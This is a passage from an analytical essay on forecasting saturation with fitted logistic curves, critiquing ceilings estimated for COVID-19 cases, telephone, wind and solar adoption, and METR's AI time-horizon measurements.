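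The forecast ceiling of 14.12 million was 1.8 times the world's total of about 8 million confirmed cases when the data ended on June 16. A logistic curve with that ceiling would already have passed its midpoint by then, but growth was still accelerating. By July 30 the total had passed 17 million, according to KFF Health News' *Over 150,000 Americans Dead With Rate Speeding Up To 1 Every Minute*, so more people had tested positive in those six weeks than in the whole pandemic before them. In September 2021, Sandberg and colleagues noted that the number of cases was at least ten times the forecast.

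Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a maximum existed and that the whole epidemic would follow one logistic curve. They report a good overall fit to the past data. The world total combined epidemics that started at different times and were under different restrictions, so there was little reason to expect a single curve to describe it.

### Later fits and shorter forecasts

Curve fits do much better once the data include the peak. For the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic in Brazil, the estimated final number of cases stabilized when the data ran slightly past the turning point, according to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*. Earlier in the epidemic, outside knowledge could help estimate when the turning point would come. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers drop from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. The closer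 the assumed turning point was to the real one, the closer the estimated total came to the estimate from the full data.

*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* gives a similar result for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. It used the Richards curve, a logistic with an extra constant that allows asymmetry. The second wave reached its inflection point on May 24. Data up to May 25 gave a ceiling of 223 cases, and data up to June 2 or later gave about 249. The first estimate was only 10% too low, but its stated range of 200 to 247 fell just short of the later value.

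In Toronto, the first wave of infections leveled off in March, and a second began in April. A forecaster could have estimated the first wave's ceiling accurately and still have been badly wrong about the outbreak. The method could detect each turning point only five to ten days after it happened.

Short forecasts are more accurate because growth has less time to depart from its recent path. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, compared eight models, including three from IHME, whose director was one of the researchers. For forecasts made in July 2020, the typical error in total deaths was 1.8% after one week and 24.6% after twelve. The one-week figure makes the models look better than they were, because most of the deaths in a running total have already happened when the forecast is made. *Effect of mitigation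 measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* found that in April, when totals were rising faster, IHME's seven-day forecasts for individual states missed by 10.7% on average.

The date of the peak was harder to forecast than deaths over the next few weeks. Friedman and colleagues found that forecasts of the peak date were typically off by 13 days when made one week ahead and by 30 days when made eight weeks ahead. The models generally put the peak too early, as logistic fits to early data tend to do.

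At least one forecast made before the peak succeeded. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* reports that a flexible growth curve, fitted one to two weeks after Italy's lockdown began, correctly predicted the peak in intensive care admissions and did better than two commonly used growth curves. This result comes from one wave in one country, under a lockdown strong enough to stop growth. Castro and colleagues' results for Spain suggest that the same method could have predicted a peak just as confidently if the lockdown had been slightly too weak to stop growth.

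### Forecasts that change the outcome

The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* contrasts epidemics with the weather. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the storm, but staying at home can change the course of an epidemic. If an alarming forecast persuades people to stay at home, fewer die and the forecast looks wrong, even though it may have been a good forecast of what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

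People and governments respond when an epidemic gets worse, so exponential growth seldom lasts. Friedman and colleagues think these responses explain why many transmission models overestimated deaths. The July forecasts from Imperial College London were typically 48% too high after six weeks.

This argument doesn't excuse the failed curve fits. An alarming forecast that people heed should turn out too high, but the AIDS, IHME and Wang forecasts all turned out too low. A reassuring forecast could in principle turn out too low because it encouraged people to relax. IHME published its lowest total with a list of states that might begin easing restrictions on May 4, though it insisted on testing and contact tracing first. Nobody has shown that the forecast changed what states did. Castro and colleagues conclude that a slowdown is no reason to put off stronger measures.

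### What is special about epidemics

Few other growing quantities double as fast as an epidemic or change as much in response to forecasts. An early epidemic can double several times while a government decides what to do, so a two-week error in the date of the peak can matter more than an error of several years in a population forecast.

A lockdown can bend an epidemic curve, but unlike logistic damping, its strength doesn't depend on how many cases have accumulated. People can strengthen, relax or reverse it at any time. A bend can be misleading in any field where growth slows because of something that doesn't intensify as the level rises, such as a one-time change in rules or prices. Growth may then continue at a lower rate or speed up again. To forecast a ceiling, a forecaster needs a reason to think that whatever slowed growth will keep strengthening until growth stops.

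Epidemics do have one advantage, which is that the population sets an upper bound on how many people can catch the disease. The bound is too high to improve most early forecasts. The world had nearly 8 billion people in 2020, more than 500 times the ceiling of 14.12 million. (It also limits the number of people infected and not the number of cases, since people can catch some diseases twice.)

Comparing a fitted ceiling with the population helps show what the forecast relies on to slow the epidemic. Wang and colleagues' ceiling was about 0.2% of the world's population. Even with ten undetected infections for every confirmed case, about 98% of people would never have been infected. Jewell and colleagues similarly observed that IHME's model implied less than 5% of people would be infected. A shortage of susceptible people could not have stopped either epidemic, so both ceilings depended on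 people continuing to avoid each other.

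## Forecasts of technology adoption

Technology adoption is a good place to test whether fitted curves can predict saturation from incomplete data. Many technologies have already completed their growth, so forecasters can check their methods against finished histories. Adoption also usually takes decades, which gives them time to refit a curve many times before growth levels off.

### Simple curves and telephones

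In *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) compared 17 growth curves on 25 series of telephone penetration from 15 countries. They fitted each curve to 20 years of data and forecast the last 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and the "local" logistic (which starts each forecast from the latest observed level) gave significantly better forecasts than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic.

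This is good evidence for choosing a simple curve over a complicated one, but weaker evidence that a simple curve can forecast saturation from early data. Each curve was fitted to 20 years of data, and the ranking pools all 25 series, so it doesn't show how well the curves forecast networks that haven't yet reached their inflection point. A ten-year forecast can also be accurate when the curve's ceiling is badly wrong. Pearl and Reed's forecasts, for example, were accurate until 1950 despite such an error.

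Meade and Islam's *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001) draws four principles from the literature. One is that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are difficult to beat. Such forecasts can still be inaccurate, since the principle only compares them with other methods. Another is that short-term forecasts are a good guide to whether a model is appropriate. This guide is unreliable for ceilings estimated from early data, because curves with similar short-term forecasts can have very different ceilings.

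In *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development* (1984), Meade doubted the value of long-term forecasts for consumable goods and found that many published uses of growth curves failed his criteria. His later presentation, *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, lists the high uncertainty of forecasts made before the inflection point as a weakness of these models.

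### Learning from 120 completed curves

Wagenvoort argues that S-curves can forecast technologies if forecasters combine them with suitable statistics and the record of earlier technologies. Starting from 1,362 series, Wagenvoort selected 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. The curve that described them best overall has the damping factor

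1 − (y/K)^(2/3)

Growth slows earlier on this curve than on a logistic curve. At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has already fallen by 22%, compared with 10% on a logistic curve. The inflection point comes at 46% of the ceiling. After Wagenvoort rescaled each history to the same ceiling, growth rate and date, this one curve accounted for 93% of the variation.

To forecast technologies that were still being adopted, Wagenvoort used Bayesian updating with the same prior for every technology. The prior's most likely ceiling is 36 times the latest observed level, whereas ordinary fits to early data often put the ceiling near twice that level. A technology at 5% of its ceiling will eventually grow 20-fold, so the prior's estimate is roughly the right size. This probably explains much of the method's success with early data.

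Wagenvoort then hid the later part of each history and forecast it from the earlier part. Sixty-eight technologies had enough data for a forecast starting at 5% of the ceiling. The median error was less than a factor of two, even for forecasts decades ahead. The logistic did worse at every horizon, and the Gompertz's long-range forecasts were systematically too low.

These results are impressive for early forecasts, but with a median error this large, up to half of the forecasts could be off by more than a factor of two. The test was also easier than real forecasting because every technology in it went on to mature, which nobody could have known when it was at 5%. Wagenvoort also took the shape of the curve from the completed histories and used the hindcast results to decide how much to widen the forecast ranges.

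Some low bias can remain, as it did for solar power. The method's median forecast from data up to 2010 was too low, and by 2024 actual solar generation was only just below the top of the 95% range.

### A ceiling for wind and solar power

*Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) fitted ordinary logistic curves to global wind and solar capacity up to 2015. It concluded that the two together would level off at about 1.6 terawatts around 2030. In its optimistic case, the ceiling was 1.8 terawatts.

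The table compares their fits with the International Renewable Energy Agency's figures for capacity at the end of 2024. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Technology | Capacity in 2015 (gigawatts) | Fitted ceiling (gigawatts) | Fitted midpoint | Capacity in 2024 (gigawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | 433 | 640–832 | 2013–2015 | about 1,130 |
| Solar | 229 | 314–397 | 2013–2014 | about 1,870 |
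| Both, fitted together | 662 | 1,218–1,633 | 2015–2017 | about 3,000 |

By 2024, solar capacity alone exceeded the optimistic ceiling for both technologies combined, and was nearly five times the upper limit of the ceiling fitted to solar. The combined fit has a ceiling about twice the latest level in its data and a midpoint close to the last year of data, both of which are usual signs of an unreliable forecast.

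The paper's own numbers gave reason to doubt the fitted ceilings. The upper limits of the separate ceilings for wind and solar add up to 1,229 gigawatts, which is almost the bottom of the range for the combined fit. Industry groups expected 461 gigawatts of solar by 2019, well above the fitted ceiling. When Hansen and colleagues added industry forecasts up to 2020 to the solar data, the ceiling rose to 665–851 gigawatts, about double the original estimate.

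Hansen and colleagues checked the method on older technologies. Using data from before 1985, they estimated the ceilings of European hydropower and world nuclear capacity to within 20%. In their fits to the full data, however, the inflection points fell in the late 1960s for hydropower and in 1982 or 1983 for nuclear power. Both came before 1985, so the check did not test forecasts made only with data from before the inflection point.

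Hansen and colleagues also suggested reasons for growth to slow. One is that solar panels all produce most at the same hours, which lowers the price of electricity at those hours and makes further panels less profitable. This effect damps growth more strongly as capacity rises, but its strength also depends, as they note, on how electricity markets work, so it doesn't imply a fixed ceiling. They acknowledged that their data could not show which mechanism caused the slowing, and that new technology could change the course of growth.

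### Was growth slowing at all?

Hansen and colleagues based their case for the logistic partly on a statistically significant fall in the percentage growth of wind power. Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, challenged the significance test. It treats each year's growth as independent evidence, but good and bad spells for an industry last several years. Rypdal estimated that deviations from the trend persisted for about four years, so two decades of wind data held no more than about five independent observations, too few to establish a decline.

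Rypdal simulated 100 histories of exponential growth with random shocks that accumulate from year to year. The actual record for wind power lay within the spread of these simulations, so the data gave no good reason to reject exponential growth in favor of a logistic curve.

For solar power, Rypdal could not estimate a ceiling. Ordinary least squares gives the most influence to the largest observations, which in a growing series are the latest few. Rypdal instead fitted the curve to the logarithms of the data, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The table shows how well logistic curves with different fixed ceilings fitted solar generation by this method.

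| Fixed ceiling (terawatt-hours a year) | Squared error of the fit |
| --- | --- |
| 550 | 0.1608 |
| 1,000 | 0.1411 |
| 10,000 | 0.1230 |
| 100,000 | 0.1214 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1212 |

The fit kept improving as the ceiling rose, so the best fit was an exponential, the limit of a logistic curve as its ceiling rises indefinitely. Above 10,000 terawatt-hours, the improvement was so small that ceilings differing by a factor of 100 fit the data almost equally well. Hansen and colleagues had found a narrow range for the solar ceiling from much the same historical data, largely because they weighted the observations differently.

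The wind data did give a ceiling, but it was less than 50% above wind generation at the time. Rypdal considered this unrealistically low because it was only half the generation in a scenario where governments kept their existing policies.

Failing to reject exponential growth doesn't show that it will continue, and Rypdal did not expect it to. As a middle course, the paper proposes a power law:

y = p·(t + t0)^q

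Here p, q and t0 are constants, and t0 is no longer a midpoint. Percentage growth falls in proportion to 1/(t + t0), but the curve has no ceiling. For wind, q was about 2, so the amount added each year would keep rising linearly. This curve fitted the latest decade very well, but a good fit was not hard to get with three constants to adjust and only nine or ten observations per technology.

### Growth in pulses

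Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* how logistic fits to the same technology can be too high at one time and too low at another. A fit made while growth is still accelerating can overshoot because it misses the coming inflection point. After the first slowdown, a fit can be too low because the slowdown looks like the approach of saturation, even though growth may pick up again. The estimated ceiling often shifts substantially with each new year of data.

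In national records of wind and solar power, a new pulse of growth after the first is common. It may follow a change in a government's subsidies, land-use rules or electricity market. In the examples Jakhmola and colleagues give, growth after the first pulse was similar to before or slower in the United States, Japan and India, and faster in China, Australia and Greece.

The sum of two logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, can describe such a history. This formalizes Pearl and Reed's idea of successive stages. Grübler, who studied the spread of technologies and institutions, also observed that a new pulse of growth sometimes follows saturation.

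Forecasting with two stacked logistic curves is harder because they have six unknowns. Before the second pulse begins, the data contain almost no information about the three that describe it.

In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026), Jakhmola and colleagues argue that the usual S-curve leaves out a long middle phase. A country's wind or solar growth typically accelerates only briefly, until the technology supplies about 3% of its electricity. Growth then continues for a long time, fluctuating around a fairly steady average pace. That pace is typically about 0.7 percentage points of electricity supply a year, which is slower than the first peak in growth.

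A logistic fit would badly underestimate saturation if growth sped up and then held steady. The curve is symmetric, so if growth is fastest when the technology supplies 3% of a country's electricity, the fitted ceiling is 6%. At a steady 0.7 percentage points a year, the country would pass that ceiling in a little over four years and could keep going. The inflection point in the data would be real, but it would mark the start of steady growth, long before saturation.

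The fastest yearly increase is easier to estimate than the ceiling, K. On a logistic curve it equals r·K/4, and Jakhmola and colleagues found it relatively stable in national data even when estimates of K varied widely. This makes sense because a country at its inflection point has already shown its fastest growth but has not yet reached its ceiling. Errors in r and K also tend to offset each other in the product r·K.

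### Forecasting from countries further along

Jakhmola and colleagues use this more stable quantity in a forecasting model called PROLONG. World solar growth is still accelerating, so the world data give little information about how it will slow. But some countries adopted solar power early and have passed their first inflection points. PROLONG uses their experience to forecast the world total in four steps.

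1. The model simulates 13,000 imaginary worlds, each with 150 countries that start at different times. Each country follows either one logistic curve or the sum of two, with random noise.
2. It cuts off the national histories at various dates and fits logistic curves to what remains. From the countries that seem to have passed their midpoints, it records the growth rates and the fastest yearly increases, along with how many such countries there are and how much of the world market they represent.
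3. A machine-learning method learns how these early national measurements relate to the growth rate and fastest increase of the whole imaginary world. It can do so because the simulation also contains the complete world history.
4. Jakhmola and colleagues then enter the measurements from real countries, and the model returns a range of forecasts for the real world.

PROLONG never estimates the world ceiling directly. Its forecasts imply one, but Jakhmola and colleagues warn against treating it as a firm estimate.

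They tested the model by hiding all data after 2015, when Hansen and colleagues' data also ended. The table shows the forecasts of each technology's share of world electricity in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic fit to world data | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential fit to world data | 13% | 12% |
| PROLONG, median forecast | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

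The logistic forecast for solar was too low by a factor of 3.5, and the exponential forecast was too high by a factor of 2.3. Actual growth lay between the two forecasts for both solar and wind, as Rypdal's middle course would suggest. PROLONG came much closer, although the actual share of wind was just below the middle half of its forecasts (7.1% to 8.8%).

Jakhmola and colleagues also tested nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones, and PROLONG again did better than either curve. Over horizons of up to 30 years, its average error for wind and solar was typically below 0.5 (a miss by a factor of about 1.7). The fitted curves often had errors above 1 (a factor of three).

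The comparison probably makes PROLONG look somewhat better than it is. Jakhmola and colleagues built versions in which countries followed single curves, double curves or a mixture, and for each technology they kept the version that did best in the hindcasts. They also designed the model after seeing how wind and solar had grown, including the pulses. A forecaster in 2015 would have had to choose without that knowledge. Even so, the gap between PROLONG and the logistic fit for solar is probably too large for these advantages to explain fully.

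PROLONG's forecasts for 2050 remain wide. Its median forecast for solar's share of world electricity is 21%, with a 90% range of 10% to 47%. Wagenvoort's method gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours of solar energy a year by 2050, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. For comparison, the world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024.

These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If world electricity generation doubled by 2050, PROLONG's median would be about 13 petawatt-hours, at the bottom of Wagenvoort's range. The top of PROLONG's range would be 29, far below Wagenvoort's median. Total generation would have to much more than double for solar to reach 80 petawatt-hours.

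Both methods did well in hindcasts and draw on technologies or countries that are further along, but they rest on different assumptions about what will carry over to the future. PROLONG relies on the yearly increases that leading countries have achieved so far, whereas growth in Wagenvoort's curve stays nearly exponential until the technology is much closer to its ceiling. Existing solar data can't show which assumption is better, because the forecasts differ most over a stage of growth that the world hasn't reached.

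### The International Energy Agency's scenarios

Forecasts of solar power can be too low even when they don't rely on fitted curves. The yearly scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, have repeatedly underestimated solar growth. These scenarios show how energy supply would develop under existing or announced policies. The IEA builds them from assumptions about policies, costs and demand, without fitting a logistic curve.

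Jakhmola and colleagues compared the solar scenarios from each year between 2014 and 2022 with what PROLONG would have forecast from the same starting point, and made a similar comparison for wind from 2008. PROLONG's median forecasts were generally higher and more accurate than the scenarios. Jakhmola and colleagues attribute this to its use of past growth patterns, which already reflect governments' tendency to introduce new policies and copy one another's.

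The IEA can fairly reply that a scenario with fixed policies is not a prediction. IHME's defenders said much the same about its projections of COVID-19 deaths. Anyone who used the IEA's scenarios as forecasts made an error similar to Hansen and colleagues' by assuming that the conditions limiting growth at the time would last.

The IEA's scenarios are no longer reliably low. Its stated-policies scenario for solar is now above the upper quartile of PROLONG's forecasts, so according to those forecasts it is more likely to be too high than too low.

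### Why the ceiling moves

Technology forecasts have also been far too high. Wagenvoort applied the thesis's method to nuclear power using data up to 1974, when output was growing by roughly 30% a year. The median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual output of about 2,500. Growth slowed after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which the earlier data could not reflect. Actual output was still within the forecast's 95% range, near the bottom.

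By contrast, the actual output of gas and hydropower rose above Wagenvoort's forecast ranges in 30-year hindcasts with a fixed ceiling. Their shares of the energy market had not increased much, but the market itself had grown by about 2% a year. When Wagenvoort let the ceiling grow at the same rate, the forecasts came close to the actual output. This correction required knowing how fast demand had grown, and it would not have suited every technology. Oil consumption grew by only about 1.3% a year over four decades, and nuclear output eventually fell.

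Forecasting a technology's share of its market avoids part of this problem, because a share can't exceed 100%, but the forecaster still has to estimate how large a share the technology will win and how large the market will become. Electric cars and electric heating, for example, increase demand for electricity, so more solar panels can be installed even if solar's share stays the same. Meade describes allowing for such changes by making the ceiling depend on outside variables, as in a model of British business telephones, but the forecaster then has to forecast those variables too.

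New uses and supportive policies can raise a technology's saturation level, while accidents, public opposition and competing technologies can lower it. Ordinary logistic fits tend to underestimate saturation, but because the level can also fall, this does not justify raising every forecast. The 1974 forecast for nuclear power, for example, was already much too high, and raising it would have increased the error.

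## Sigmoids fitted to AI capability over time

A forecaster who fits a sigmoid to the abilities of AI models doesn't know whether there is a ceiling, whereas forecasters of solar power know that the electricity market is finite, even if they disagree about its size. Much of the argument about whether AI abilities are leveling off concerns the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

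### A measure with no built-in maximum

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. The shortest tasks take a person seconds and the longest take many hours. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, but this curve describes how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and has nothing to do with growth over time. METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

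p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks.

A test score can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off however much models improve. The time horizon can keep rising as long as there are longer tasks to attempt, so it is a better measure for judging whether growth is exponential. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

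METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to the growth of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that a logistic curve fitted only to data from its left side has a problem of practical identifiability, where small changes in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes".

### A midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used least squares to fit a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

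The fitted ceiling is twice the time horizon at the inflection point, June 6, 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on June 6, so the ceiling is roughly 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, would already have been at 84% of that ceiling.

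Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for growth to slow. Since September 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

h = γ1·B(d)·(1 + γ2·R(d))

B and R are logistic curves for base and reasoning ability, d is the release date, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For models without reasoning, the R term is zero. The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning ability. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then leveled off.

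They prove that a product of several such curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then by shrinking percentages as the components saturate one after another, and finally levels off. An apparently smooth exponential could therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, and growth would end when no new one arrived. This is a serious possibility, much like Pearl and Reed's successive stages. But in the theorem, percentage growth can only fall as components saturate, while METR's data showed it rising. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

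### Why the sigmoid fitted so well

The squared errors in this comparison are in minutes, so the latest models dominate the fit. A curve that put GPT-4's time horizon at zero, instead of about 5 minutes, would add as much squared error as a curve that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by 3%. The estimated ceiling therefore depends on a handful of models from 2025. Rypdal found the same sensitivity to weighting in solar power.

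The comparison with METR's exponential is also unfair. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which minimizes percentage errors, but Ge and colleagues scored it on errors in minutes. They acknowledge this, and that they tested every curve only on the data used to fit it.

Their own results show how much the method of fitting matters.

| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error |
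| --- | --- | --- |
| Single logistic | Error in minutes | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Likelihood of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Error in logarithms | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | Likelihood of the task results | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

The model with two exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential almost exactly if its reasoning term is set close to zero, yet it scored more than eight times worse. Most of that difference must come from the fits optimizing different objectives, so the gap between 27 and 340 is weak evidence about the shape of growth.

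Ge and colleagues give no confidence interval for the ceiling, but the three-point formula gives an idea of how wide it would be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were released at almost equal intervals of about 134 days, with time horizons of 56, 109 and 173 minutes. The logistic curve through these points has a ceiling of 278 minutes. The curve would have had no finite ceiling if the last horizon had been above 212 minutes, which is only 23% higher than METR's estimate and within its confidence interval of 81 to 411 minutes.

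Part of this uncertainty is shared by all the models, because they attempt the same tasks, so comparisons between models are more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, replacing the third point, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with another model released in the same month removes the ceiling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), which makes growth across the three points faster than exponential, and the formula returns a negative K.

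A personal blog, *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted another logistic curve to METR's data in early 2026, after the series jumped again. The curve's ceiling was about 17 days, roughly 120 times the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' fit. The blog is a weak source for a forecast, but the gap between the two ceilings illustrates METR's objection to such fits.

### What happened next

Ge and colleagues' data did not include METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR published on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the preprint. The table compares this result and later ones with the implied ceiling of 3.4 hours.

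| Model | METR's result published | Time horizon (hours) | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 | 8 |

The result for Opus 4.5 did not refute the ceiling by itself, since its confidence interval started at 1.8 hours. The later numbers come from different sets of tasks. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and this change alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, which is above the ceiling.

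A fairer comparison raises the ceiling by the same 55%, to about 5.3 hours. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, published two weeks after the preprint, is still more than twice as high. The lower end of its confidence interval is also 5.3 hours, so judging by this one result, the ceiling was very probably too low.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update as of November 2026, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR built these tasks because the old suite could no longer measure the best models, so the 27-hour figure can't simply be added to the old series. But the change of tasks alone is very unlikely to explain a figure eight times the fitted ceiling.

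The second model also seems to have failed. On METR's seven-month doubling trend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute time horizon in February 2025 would have grown to between four and five hours by July 2026, when the two forecasts separated. A logistic component can at most double after its inflection point, and base ability would already be almost flat, so the model's plateau would be around ten hours at most. Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026, four months before the predicted inflection point.

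Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a firm forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible and left it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning was likely. Their argument about fragility still holds, because a good exponential fit doesn't show that growth will continue. But they also concluded that the increase in AI capabilities "is not exponential" and was plateauing or possibly linear, which later measurements contradict.

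### Running short of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it have a limited length. In March 2026, the longest task in METR's suite was under 30 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks were estimated to take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those.

A model's estimated time horizon becomes very uncertain once the model solves most of the long tasks in the suite, whereas its score on the suite would flatten, as it does at benchmark saturation. The logistic curve fitted to the model's success rates has to extend beyond the longest tasks to reach the length at which the model would fail half the time, and the curve's path there depends on a few results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval around the estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

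METR tested how far different choices would move the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6:

- Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though this improves the model's record. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve and push the point where it crosses 50% further out.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.
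- Other reasonable curves for the success rate lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

Correcting for errors in task lengths lowers the estimate because some of the longest tasks probably rank that high only because METR overestimated their length, which makes a model that solves them seem more capable than it is. All of these corrections reduce the latest horizons, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from the task suite. When each correction is applied on its own, METR's central estimates for Opus 4.6 are still above the adjusted ceiling of 5.3 hours.

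Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data treating human completion times as uncertain and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor also multiplies the ceiling of a fitted sigmoid by that factor, but leaves the doubling time and the inflection date unchanged.

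The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more. When METR enlarged its task suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because estimates for older models dropped and those for newer models rose. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

### Comparing curves on unseen data

Ge and colleagues compared curves by how well they fitted existing data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, used a stricter test. It fitted eight candidate curves to data from the earliest AI models in a series and predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. Its main measure was the prediction error over the following six months.

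The test covered four measures of AI ability: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index of general capability, an index of mathematics results, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon represents exponential growth in the time horizon itself.

On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, and there was no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

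Epoch AI agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning models changed the trend. Ge and colleagues assumed that the gains from reasoning would follow a sigmoid, so they had to estimate when those gains would slow. Epoch AI fitted a line with no slowdown, and that line predicted the next six months well.

This is better evidence about near-term growth than a fit to past data, but it doesn't test for a ceiling, because none of the eight candidate curves could level off. One did allow growth to slow at a single bend. Even with a sigmoid among the candidates, a six-month forecast would seldom distinguish it from an exponential. Several accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to give reasoning models a separate line.

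### Counting AI systems instead of measuring them

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, forecast the course of AI from the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research. The fitted midpoint of the third wave, based on deep learning, was in mid-2024, after the data ended. They expected this wave to level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough came first.

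The plateau date follows almost directly from the curve's midpoint and width. Jin and colleagues define the end of a wave as two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached about 97% of its ceiling. For the third wave, one standard deviation is 7.9 years, so the wave ends in 2040. The data contain no observations from the second half of the wave, so this date can be calculated only by assuming that the curve is symmetric.

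The fitted midpoint falls just after the last observation, which is a familiar warning sign. The ceiling is another, at about 1,740 systems, or 2.3 times the fitted total of about 770 in 2023. The curve accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the past data, but it had three constants for each wave.

Jin and colleagues also fitted academic systems, industrial systems and collaborations separately. These three curves add up to about 770 systems in 2023, the same as the curve fitted to the total. But their ceilings add up to only about 1,255, and the ceiling fitted to the total is 39% higher. The fits to wind and solar power were inconsistent in the same way.

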